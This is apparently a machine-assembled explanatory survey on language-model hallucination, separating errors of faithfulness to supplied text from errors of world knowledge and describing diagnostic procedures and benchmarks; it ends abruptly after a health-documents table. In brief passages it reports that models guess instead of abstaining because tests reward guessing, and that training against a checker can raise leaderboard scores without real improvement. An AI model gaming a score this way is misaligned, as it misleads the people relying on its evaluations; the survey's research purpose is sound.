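# Faithfulness to context and errors of world knowledge in language models

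## Two kinds of false statement: about the supplied text and about the world

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time from everything before it. Chatbots, search assistants and summarising tools run on such models. Their output is usually fluent and sometimes false. Researchers call the false statements "hallucination", a word that covers at least two faults with different causes.

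Two users ask a model what year a certain company opened for business. The first pastes the company's annual report into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The report gives 1987, but the model answers 1978. The second user pastes nothing, and the model answers 1991. Both answers are wrong, and they look alike on the screen. Supplying the report would probably correct the 1991 answer, but it can't correct the 1978 answer, because the model already had the report when it gave that one.

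### How a model arrives at an answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets every token "weight and aggregate information from other tokens" (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). In models that write text, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. Self-attention is carried out by many components called attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A date on the third page of an annual report can thus reach the position where the model is producing its answer. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the process again.

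The other source of information is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Developers set them mainly in pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*). The model predicts the word after "the capital of France is" better if its weights somehow encode the answer, so they come to store facts as a by-product. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) contrasts this "parametric memory" with "activation memory", the temporary states that a model computes while reading a prompt, which leave the weights unchanged.

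A language model can draw on stored knowledge, which is the facts encoded in its weights during training, and on supplied text, which is a document, passage or search result in the prompt. The literature usually calls these "parametric knowledge" and "context". Question answering is open-book with a supplied text and closed-book without one.

A language model uses both the supplied text and its stored knowledge to predict each word, and the finished sentence doesn't show which source a word came from. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two sources give different answers. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the supplied text in such conflicts.

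### Two standards, four combinations

A reading error is a statement that contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text when the task is to follow that text. A knowledge error is a false statement about the world that the model produces from its stored knowledge.

Whether a departure from the supplied text counts as an error depends on what the user wanted, which can't be determined from the answer alone. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that opens with the news that Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. The model should normally rely on this text over whatever it learned earlier, but not when an attacker has planted a false claim in the prompt.

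Whether a statement follows the supplied text is separate from whether it is true of the world, so there are four combinations. The example in the table comes from *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025). Google was actually founded in 1998.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the text** | Text gives 1998, model answers 1998 | Text gives 2001, model answers 2001 |
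| **Unfaithful to the text** | Text gives 2001, model answers 1998 | Text gives 1998, model answers 2001 |

Most of the trouble comes from the case where the text gives 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text. If the model took 1998 from its stored knowledge, this is a memory override, a reading error in which a fact from training displaces what the text gives. The answer helps someone who only wants to know Google's age, but it hides the draft's mistake from someone checking the draft for errors. A model that does the same with a contract whose terms changed last month will give the old terms.

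Suppose the correct date is 1998. If the supplied text gives 2001 and the model answers 2001, the answer is false, but the model has summarised the text faithfully and the error comes from the document. If the text gives 1998 and the model still answers 2001, the cause is unclear. The model may have misread the text, or a false date stored in its weights may have overridden the correct one.

A single date makes the matter look simpler than it is, since most answers contain several atomic claims, single statements that one can check one by one. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards out for an answer with claims *c* and a reference *R*, which in their case is the short model answer that comes with a quiz question:

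- Faithfulness fails if *R* does not support some claim *c*.
- Factual correctness fails if *R* contradicts some claim *c*, or if some specific claim *c* is untrue.

The two rules give different verdicts on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. Such answers had a large effect on the results of a study by Valjakka and colleagues, who collected 900 answers from three small models, had a person label each for factual correctness, and asked other models to judge the same answers. With a prompt worded for faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had accepted. With a prompt worded for factual correctness, it flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so the results also depend on how the judge model interprets a vague instruction.

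Knowledge errors also come in more than one sort, and some involve facts that are nearly impossible to learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown or absent from the text. But most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so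 a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

Models also misstate facts that were available to them. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training data for the sources of false claims. When models gave the wrong colleges for US senators, the data often contained the correct ones. It also often contained the names of software packages that models had invented. For a third group of errors, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make a similar distinction by rephrasing the question and checking the model's answers. If some rephrasing brings out the correct answer, the model had the fact and misapplied it. If none does, the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it, though an untried rephrasing might have worked.

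### The competing vocabularies

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, recall that "hallucination" began as a positive term in computer vision, where it meant filling in plausible detail, for instance when sharpening a blurred picture. In work on text, it first meant a machine translation unrelated to the original sentence, according to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. There was always a source to compare the output with, and whether the output was true rarely came up.

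The distinction arose in research on summarization. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added something that a reader could not infer from the article. One summary made an intrinsic error by calling the mayoral candidate Sadiq Khan a former mayor. Another dated the election to 2016, which was correct but extrinsic. By this count, 76.9% of the sentences written by the BBC's own journalists contained a hallucination, mostly because these opening sentences include facts that the rest of the article leaves out. In the machine-written summaries, however, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Those systems are long obsolete, so the percentage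 is little guide to current models, but the terms are still used.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have not kept their original meaning. Ji and colleagues call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. The 2020 definition by Maynez and colleagues is close to this, but it sorts errors by where their material came from rather than by how the output relates to the source. If the source gives the year 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer contradicts the source, so Ji and colleagues would call it intrinsic. Under the older definition, taken literally, it is extrinsic, because 1998 appears nowhere in the source.

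*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) departs further from earlier usage. It uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for everything inconsistent with the input, including additions that the input does not support. An unsupported detail in a summary, previously extrinsic, is therefore now intrinsic. The paper defines hallucination by what the model had access to because judging truth requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or contested. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies, since abstention prevents fabrication without adding any knowledge, while a search adds knowledge.

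One drawback of this definition is that a falsehood supported by the training data does not count as a hallucination, so many of the invented software packages in HALoGEN would be excluded. Another is that outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so HalluLens has to assume in its test tasks that the data include Wikipedia.

Other papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently, so readers have to check each paper's definition. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts "the training data or external reality", which combines two standards that Bang and colleagues want to separate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency, with no source involved.

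Huang and colleagues instead use the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. One example is the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text, or the model's own earlier reasoning. In their example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges.

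Hajji and colleagues object to this division, citing the Google example. They argue that under it, any factually correct output counts as faithful, so the answer 1998 goes undetected even though it contradicts the text. They conclude that the division confuses the source of an error (a mismatch with the input, or ignorance of the world) with the standard for judging it (consistency, or correctness). They prefer the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", used roughly as in HalluLens. They credit this usage to Ji and colleagues, but that survey defines both terms relative to the source content, not training data.

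A defender can reasonably reply that Huang and colleagues define "context inconsistency" without reference to truth, so the answer 1998 counts as one. Maynez and colleagues found that 7.8% of their best system's summaries were unfaithful yet factual, which would be impossible if every factual summary were faithful. The collapse that Hajji and colleagues describe can occur only when a researcher treats the same thing as both source and fact. Ji and colleagues had already warned of this, citing work that takes the input document as the "fact" and so makes "faithful" and "factual" indistinguishable.

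The objection is partly right. Factuality and faithfulness are two tests that can apply to the same sentence, but a taxonomy with two categories makes it easy to file each error under only one. Neither test identifies the cause of an error. An answer that fails both may come from a misread line or from a false fact in the weights. The replacement has the same problem, since Hajji and colleagues define intrinsic errors by a standard (the output contradicts or oversteps the input) and extrinsic errors largely by a cause (a gap in knowledge).

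To try to resolve the dispute over the word "hallucination", Liu and colleagues ask anyone using it to first specify what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source wins in a conflict. For a summary, the truth is the document, and nothing overrides it. For a closed-book question, the truth is the world, and the model sees none of it. Specifying these things makes definitions comparable, though it doesn't settle the dispute over terms. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

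### Failures of neither kind

Some wrong answers come from the supplied text, rather than from misreading it or from a defect in what the model learned. Many systems run a search and put the results into the prompt. If a user asks when a company was founded and the search returns the page of another company with a similar name, the model may accurately copy the other company's founding year. The answer is faithful to the page but false about the company the user asked about, so the search needs fixing.

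Researchers disagree about whether outdated answers count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended in September 2023 and which, when asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games, names Tokyo. They do not count this as hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Huang and colleagues, however, list outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination. A test scored against current facts will record a knowledge error, but for diagnosis it is better to record such errors separately, because the model learned and correctly recalled a fact that later became outdated.

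The third kind of error is faulty arithmetic. Liu and colleagues use an invented news item in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion against expectations of $2.3 billion. Suppose a model quotes both figures correctly but puts the shortfall at $300 million. It has read the text properly and lacks no fact about the world, but it has subtracted incorrectly. Existing taxonomies tend to group such mistakes with reading errors. Huang and colleagues classify dividing 8 by 2 and getting 3 as a faithfulness error, and Kalai and colleagues treat a miscount of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination. A published faithfulness score may therefore include calculation mistakes as well as misread passages.

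## How to tell which kind of error an answer contains

Take again the company whose annual report gives 1987 as its opening year, and the model that has the report in its prompt but answers 1978. By changing the prompt and watching how the answer changes, a tester can find out whether the model misread the report or recalled a false date. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, lists three changes that separate failures with the same visible result: supplying a passage known to be correct, replacing it with a plausible false one, and moving it within an otherwise identical prompt. Four further checks complete the procedure:

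1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Check that the supplied text contains the answer.
3. Ask the question closed-book.
4. Ask it with the correct passage.
5. Ask it with one fact in the passage altered.
6. Ask it with the answer sentence deleted.
7. Move the passage within the prompt.

The instruction to the model should stay the same from the fourth step on. *MisleadQA* (2026) reran 959 questions with a new instruction to follow the text. When the prompt held only the passage supporting the correct answer, the share of correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, although the passage had not changed. A tester who rewords the instruction between two steps could easily attribute such a drop to the passage. The software also usually picks words with some randomness, so it takes several attempts at each step to show that a changed answer isn't due to chance.

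### Splitting the answer into claims

A long answer can contain a reading error in one sentence and a knowledge error in the next, so each claim has to be checked separately. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) uses a common method in which a judge model lists the claims in the answer, marks each one "Yes" or "No" according to whether the source supports it, and copies the supporting sentence for every "Yes". The faithfulness score is the share of supported claims.

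Two tests can score the same answer differently only because their rules differ. The judge in *RankJudge* (2026) must accept reasonable inferences from several statements, even if no single sentence contains the conclusion. A judge that demands one supporting sentence would reject some of the same claims. Testers also differ in how they combine judgments of individual claims into a score. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, label a whole summary as hallucinated if any of its claims is. A summary with nine supported claims out of ten would be labeled hallucinated under this rule, but would score 90% if the score were the share of supported claims.

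Automatic judges are especially likely to misclassify claims that are true but absent from the source. Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,336 summaries of news articles. They added a correct description that the article lacked to some summaries, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast". They added a wrong one to others, such as "a city in America", and left the rest unchanged. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was true. GPT-4o correctly classified 94.9% of the summaries with a false addition, but only 40.5% of those with a true one. With a prompt to think step by step, its accuracy on true additions fell to 21.8%.

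Qi and colleagues then examined 30 of the errors that GPT-4o made while reasoning step by step. In 63.3% of them, it found no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the added detail came from the article. One summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", though the article did not. GPT-4o said the phrase was factual but irrelevant, and marked the summary as faithful. In another 30% of the errors, it noticed a hallucination but mistook the true detail for a false one. GPT-4o would therefore score somewhat better if it only had to decide whether the summary was faithful.

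This weakness matters for diagnosis because a memory override often produces a true claim that the text doesn't support, and a judge model that has learned the same fact will tend to accept it as supported. GPT-4o is an old judge, and newer ones may be stricter. GPT-5.4 was stricter in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, though the reference there was only a short quiz answer. Requiring the judge to quote its evidence helps with any model, since a person or a simple program can check whether the quoted sentence is in the text.

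### Checking that the text contains the answer

The next check is whether the text contains an answer to the question, since a model can't take an answer from a text that lacks one. This is easy to misjudge because a text can be on exactly the right subject and still not answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A text explaining that the error results from mistyped addresses or deleted pages is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory. A text that places room 404 at CERN answers the question, whether or not the story is true.

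*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when a text contains enough information to answer a question. A text is sufficient context if and only if there is an answer that is plausible for the question given the information in the text. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, and the answer in the text may be false. For example, a text that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 is still sufficient context for a question about the founding year.

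The definition is strict about gaps and ambiguity. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. A text that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient for answering where Bob was born.

A model can do this check fairly well. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Searching the text for the known correct answer gave the right label in 80.9% of cases. But the check allows only a yes or no, and *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that such labels can't represent a question that the text covers only in part. For a question with several parts, it is better to check each part separately.

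Benchmarks often fail this check. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions that Joren and colleagues sampled came with insufficient text. A low score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model reads badly. Joren and colleagues also looked at what models did when the text lacked the answer. These were models from 2024, so the percentages are history, but they show how hard it is to interpret an answer without this check:

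- The leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think that most of these answers came from stored knowledge, but they also found lucky guesses on yes/no questions, texts that supplied one missing link in a chain of facts, and mistakes by the automatic rater. Some correct answers remained even after they removed every question that the model could answer closed-book.
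- Models abstained less once they had any text, sufficient or not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions closed-book and on 52% with search results. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the drop was from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o hardly changed.
- The small model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without a text and to 66.1% with an insufficient one, as Rashtchian and Juan report. Some of that rise may reflect harder questions, for which a search is also less likely to find the answer.

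If the text doesn't contain the answer and the model was told to use only the text, any substantive answer is a reading error, even a correct one. The model should have abstained, and the search may also need fixing. The remaining steps apply when the text does contain the answer.

### Asking without the text, then with it

Asking the question closed-book, without the annual report, shows whether the model could have produced the answer from stored knowledge. If it repeatedly answers 1978, a false date in its weights probably overrode the 1987 in the report. If it gives a different year each time or answers "I don't know", it more likely misread the report.

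The evidence is weaker when the closed-book answer is wrong, because a model can fail to recall a fact under one wording of a question and produce it under another. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) ran the closed-book check on 1,386 cases from its study of the influence of supplied documents. The model gave neither of the two candidate answers in 1,131 cases and gave the correct one in 175. The paper calls the result "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge". A correct closed-book answer can also mislead, since it may be a guess, especially when there are only two options.

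The tester then supplies only the correct passage, here the paragraph of the annual report that gives the opening year. If the model answers 1987, it can read the paragraph, and something about the full report caused the error, such as its length or the other dates in it. If it still answers 1978, the report's length didn't cause the error. But a correct answer at this step proves little if the model was also right closed-book, because it could have ignored the paragraph.

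An invented example shows how much this can distort a test score. A tester has 200 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The model answers 120 of them correctly closed-book. With the passages, the results are:

| Invented data | Right closed-book | Wrong closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 120 | 80 |
| Right with the passage | 118 | 68 |
| Wrong with the passage | 2 | 12 |
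| Failure rate with the passage | 1.7% | 15% |

Overall, the model gets 186 of 200 answers right (93%) with the passages. That figure combines two very different failure rates. A misreading usually produces a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the fact, but a model that knows it can misread or skip the passage and still answer correctly.

The samples are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.5–6% and 9–24%, don't overlap. A more serious alternative is that passages about facts the model hasn't learned may be harder to read, since those facts tend to be obscure. To rule this out, the tester has to make the known facts unfamiliar while leaving the rest of each passage unchanged.

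### Altering one fact

In the invented test, the tester takes the 120 questions that the model can answer closed-book and changes the answer in each passage to something false but plausible. The model follows the altered text in 96 cases, gives the remembered fact in 18 and gives something else in 6. Its failure rate on these questions rises from 1.7% to 20% (24 of 120). Difficulty can't explain the increase, because only one fact in each passage has changed. When the model knows a fact and the passage states it correctly, the model can answer from memory, which hides reading errors.

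The 18 remembered answers are memory overrides. The other 6 are misreadings of some other sort, unless the tester's edit garbled a passage. The 20% error rate does not show how often the model misreads ordinary documents, because the edits create a knowledge conflict and most documents agree with what the model has learned. In some of the 18 cases, the model may have read the original passage correctly and departed from the text only when the edited version conflicted with its memory. The 20% is a better guide to documents that differ from the training data, such as an amended contract.

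The same step works on a single answer. The tester changes 1987 to 1994 wherever the annual report gives it as the opening year. If the model answers 1994, it is following the text. If it answers 1987, it must have remembered the true date, since the report no longer contains it. If it still answers 1978, the date probably comes from memory or from another part of the report.

Testers can alter a passage in several ways. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage, gives a single fact a different invented value in each, and asks the same question about both. A model that uses the passage will answer with the value in each copy, so the tester doesn't need to know what the model remembers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and always supplies five passages, so that the number of passages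 can't explain a difference between conditions. In *Memory vs. Context?*, all 31 models were more likely to give the altered answer when a fluent passage elaborated on the false claim than when the prompt merely stated it. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without an example of the altered text.

A real experiment supports the main lesson of the invented one, though the effect is smaller. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones while keeping the structure of each text and question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the original material and 92.30% with the fictitious material, so its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78. Its score on the familiar material had overstated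 its ability to work from a text.

However, when the nine models in this experiment failed a reasoning question about a fictitious text, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. In the invented test, the remembered fact accounted for 18 of the 24 failures. One likely reason for the difference is that Tighidet and colleagues replaced everything, which left little in the text to cue a model's memory of the original, whereas changing one fact leaves all the familiar names in place. A low rate of remembered answers therefore doesn't show that memory had no effect on a score, and Tighidet and colleagues don't know how familiarity helps.

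### Deleting the answer sentence

In the sixth step, the tester removes only the sentence that contains the answer. If the model still answers 1978 when the annual report no longer gives the opening year, it can't have got the date by misreading that sentence. If it now says that the report doesn't give the year, its earlier answer depended on the sentence, which suggests a misreading. The model may still have a stored date and be following the instruction not to use it.

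*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this comparison. It has 3,344 questions, each paired with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains the answer. One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The full passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the shortened one stops after "education". The instruction tells the model to use only the passage and to say "I don't know" if the passage is insufficient.

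A judge model labels every response as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). If *y*⁺ is the response to the full passage and *y*⁻ the response to the shortened one, the main measures are these probabilities:

| Measure | Definition | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | P(*y*⁻ ∈ {C, W}) | Answered without the evidence |
| Over-abstention | P(*y*⁺ = IDK) | Abstained despite the evidence |
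| Leakage | P(*y*⁻ = C) | Gave the reference answer without the evidence |
| Decision accuracy | P(*y*⁺ ∈ {C, W} and *y*⁻ = IDK) | Answered and abstained at the right times |
| Strict accuracy | P(*y*⁺ = C and *y*⁻ = IDK) | Did so, and answered correctly |

A model that always answers gets a strict accuracy of zero, and so does one that always abstains. Leakage is only a rough measure of how much a model relies on memory. It includes lucky guesses, and it misses cases where the model recalls something false, because those count as wrong answers.

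Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, and found that 35 over-answered substantially more often than they over-abstained. The results for Qwen3.6-27B show why pairing matters. A test that used only full passages would favour the version with reasoning, which answered 81.4% of questions correctly, against 78.5% without reasoning. But the reasoning version abstained on only 43.4% of the shortened passages, against 72.2%, and its strict accuracy was 33.8%, against 55.2%. All 39 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

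Deleting an answer from a passage is hard because the passage often implies the same fact elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite 2,000 passages for two parts of the benchmark, and two postgraduate students then checked whether the evidence was gone. They kept 76.2% of the rewrites in one part and 79.1% in the other. Without such a check, a tester could count a model as over-answering when it had correctly used a clue left in the passage.

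### Moving the passage

The last step changes only the passage's position in the prompt. The tester moves the paragraph about the company's opening from the middle of the prompt to the beginning, then to the end. If the model answers 1987 in one position and 1978 in another, it can use the paragraph but doesn't do so reliably in every position. If the answer is wrong in every position, the error has another cause.

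This step, too, needs a fact that the model doesn't know or that the tester has altered. Otherwise the model can answer correctly from memory wherever the paragraph is, and the test will show no effect of position. Moving the paragraph also changes the text around it. If it was next to another date in the middle of the report, the answer may improve because the two dates are now separated. Trying several positions, with different surrounding text each time, helps to distinguish the effect of position from the effect of nearby text.

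Emphasising the correct passage may also improve an answer only because the model favours prominent text. Huang recommends that these tests include a comparison in which the emphasised passage is wrong. If the model follows a wrong passage at the start of the prompt over a correct one further down, then moving the correct passage to the start fixed the answer without making the model better at choosing between sources.

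## Testing whether a model follows the text it is given

Testers compare models by giving each one the same questions and texts and scoring the answers. The meaning of the score depends on the texts. If they contain the answers, a wrong answer is usually a misreading. If they lack the answers, the model should decline to answer. If they contradict what the model learned in training, the score mostly shows whether the model follows the text or its training. Testers call the result "faithfulness" in all three cases, but a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

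### When the text contains the answer

Many faithfulness scores come from summaries. The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the source document doesn't support. A small model, HHEM, checks each summary against its source because people couldn't read thousands of summaries for every new release. The ranking therefore depends on HHEM's accuracy. To test how checkers do on hard cases, Bao and colleagues built the benchmark FaithBench from summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed, and had people annotate them.

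Training a model to score well on a checker can also make the checker's scores less reliable. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, used a version of HHEM to reward small models for faithful reasoning, and added safeguards to keep the models from earning the reward without becoming more faithful. A developer who trained a model against HHEM without such safeguards could raise its place on the leaderboard without improving its summaries.

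Summaries of real events have a further weakness as tests, because a model can get a detail right from memory. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, avoided this by hiding invented facts about fictional characters in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about two million tokens long. They cut the text to between 10% and 100% of each model's context window and varied the position of the facts from near the beginning to the end. Averaged over all lengths and positions, Deepseek-v3.2-chat found 99.4% of the facts, Gemini-2.5-flash 98.4%, ChatGPT-5-mini 96.4% and Claude-4.5-haiku 78.7%. These are cheap models from 2025. Claude-4.5-haiku's score fell to 58.5% on questions that required an inference from the facts.

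Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text in nine patterns. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten when they lay mostly near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle. They calculate that chance would produce this difference about one time in 100,000, and conclude that the weakness is structural. But their calculation treats the ten failures as independent, and the ten questions in each pattern came from a single quiz on a single text, so one bad run could have produced all ten failures.

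Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, go further in controlling the text. In HalluWorld a program knows the whole truth, because the questions are about small artificial or recorded worlds: rooms on a grid with doors, fires and floods, chess positions, and the record of commands typed into a Linux computer. The model reads a description and gives a short answer that a program can check, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. These are the error rates of GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning, which had the lowest overall rate in all three worlds:

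| What the question requires | Grid | Chess | Linux record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading something off the current description | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Keeping track of earlier events | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes or consequences | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognising that the evidence is missing | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Combining several of these | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread what the text stated outright. Most of its errors in the grid world came from predictions, such as which tiles a flood would cover in a few steps. Liu and colleagues count these as hallucinations because the answers are false in the reference world. But a model can read the position of every flooded tile correctly and then miscalculate how the water spreads. An overall HalluWorld score is therefore a poor measure of reading unless reading and prediction errors are reported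 separately.

More reasoning reduced some errors and increased others. It cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's reading errors in the grid world from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its errors about consequences from 19.7% to 24.0%. In chess, GPT-5.5 made errors on 48.3% of questions without reasoning and on 0.3% with it. The set-up explains part of such gaps, because models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for an answer, while reasoning models had about 16,000 for reasoning.

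The layout of the text also affects accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong on 15.4% of grid questions when the description was a list of objects and on 29.0% when it was a map drawn in letters and symbols. Someone who finds that a model has misread a table or diagram can write out the same content as sentences to test whether the layout caused the error.

A correct final answer can also hide misreadings on the way to it. Nie and colleagues gave two small reasoning models news articles with questions, and had a larger model check both the answers and every sentence of the reasoning against the article:

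| Share free of unfaithful statements | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Every step of the reasoning | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| The steps that matter for the answer | 39.1% | 52.9% |

The 6% makes the problem look worse than it is, because one unfaithful sentence fails a whole chain. If each sentence had a 95% chance of being faithful, a chain of 20 sentences would pass only 36% of the time. The bottom row is more informative because it excludes remarks that had no bearing on the answer, and it is still much lower than the top row.

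Nie and colleagues then tested whether the faulty steps could lead to unfaithful answers. They took cases where the answer was correct but a step was unfaithful, and had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the misread detail in each. They kept the question that caused the most errors, which partly explains the high rates they found: the models answered 59.5% and 48.8% of these questions unfaithfully. Still, the results show that many of the faulty steps were real misreadings, and that they didn't affect the original answer only because the question was about something else.

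### When the text lacks the answer or contradicts itself

FaithEval, a benchmark by Ming and colleagues, has separate parts for texts that lack the answer, texts that contradict themselves and texts that contradict common knowledge. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting leading models to new fields, uses the first two parts, which have 2,400 and 1,500 questions. It relates both to legal work, where case files can be incomplete or inconsistent.

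In one unanswerable question, the model has to determine whether more people drove to work alone or carpooled in 2009. The text gives the number who drove alone in 2009, but its carpooling figures are only from 2015. The correct answer is "unknown", but a model that overlooks one of the dates will compare the two numbers. In an example of an inconsistent text, two documents give different names for the same character, and the model has to report the disagreement.

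Claim-by-claim checking fails when a text contradicts itself. If the text gives two conflicting names and the model answers with one of them, a judge that looks for a supporting sentence will find one and mark the claim as supported. FaithEval counts the same answer as wrong.

When an answer was missing, GPT-5.5 failed to recognise this 0.1% of the time in HalluWorld's grid and 23.1% of the time in the Linux records. A likely reason is the length of the Linux records, which run to between 30,000 and 60,000 characters. A model can find a fact in a single passage, but it has to take account of the whole text to conclude that the fact is absent. Liu and colleagues had also kept only the Linux questions that the model writing them rated as difficult. Zhang and colleagues, whose paired passages showed that most models answer too readily, suggest another cause, which is that much of today's training,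 like most tests, gives no credit for correctly declining to answer.

Some HalluWorld prompts also contain contradictions. In some chess questions, the prompt shows the correct board along with a line of code that describes the position with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% without the false code to 4.0% with it. In some grid rooms, a signpost contradicts what the model can observe, and even strong models partly relied on the signpost. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 28.4% without a notice board to 42.0% with an accurate one. The rules on the board seem to have disrupted its reasoning whether or not they were true.

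Real documents contradict each other less neatly. For Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, the material was 1,840 documents about 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They arranged the documents in 920 pairs with opposite answers, and used scientific evidence to decide which answer was correct. The documents average 2,347 words. The models had to answer yes or no, first without a document and then with different combinations:

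| Correct answers | No document | Correct one | Incorrect one | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

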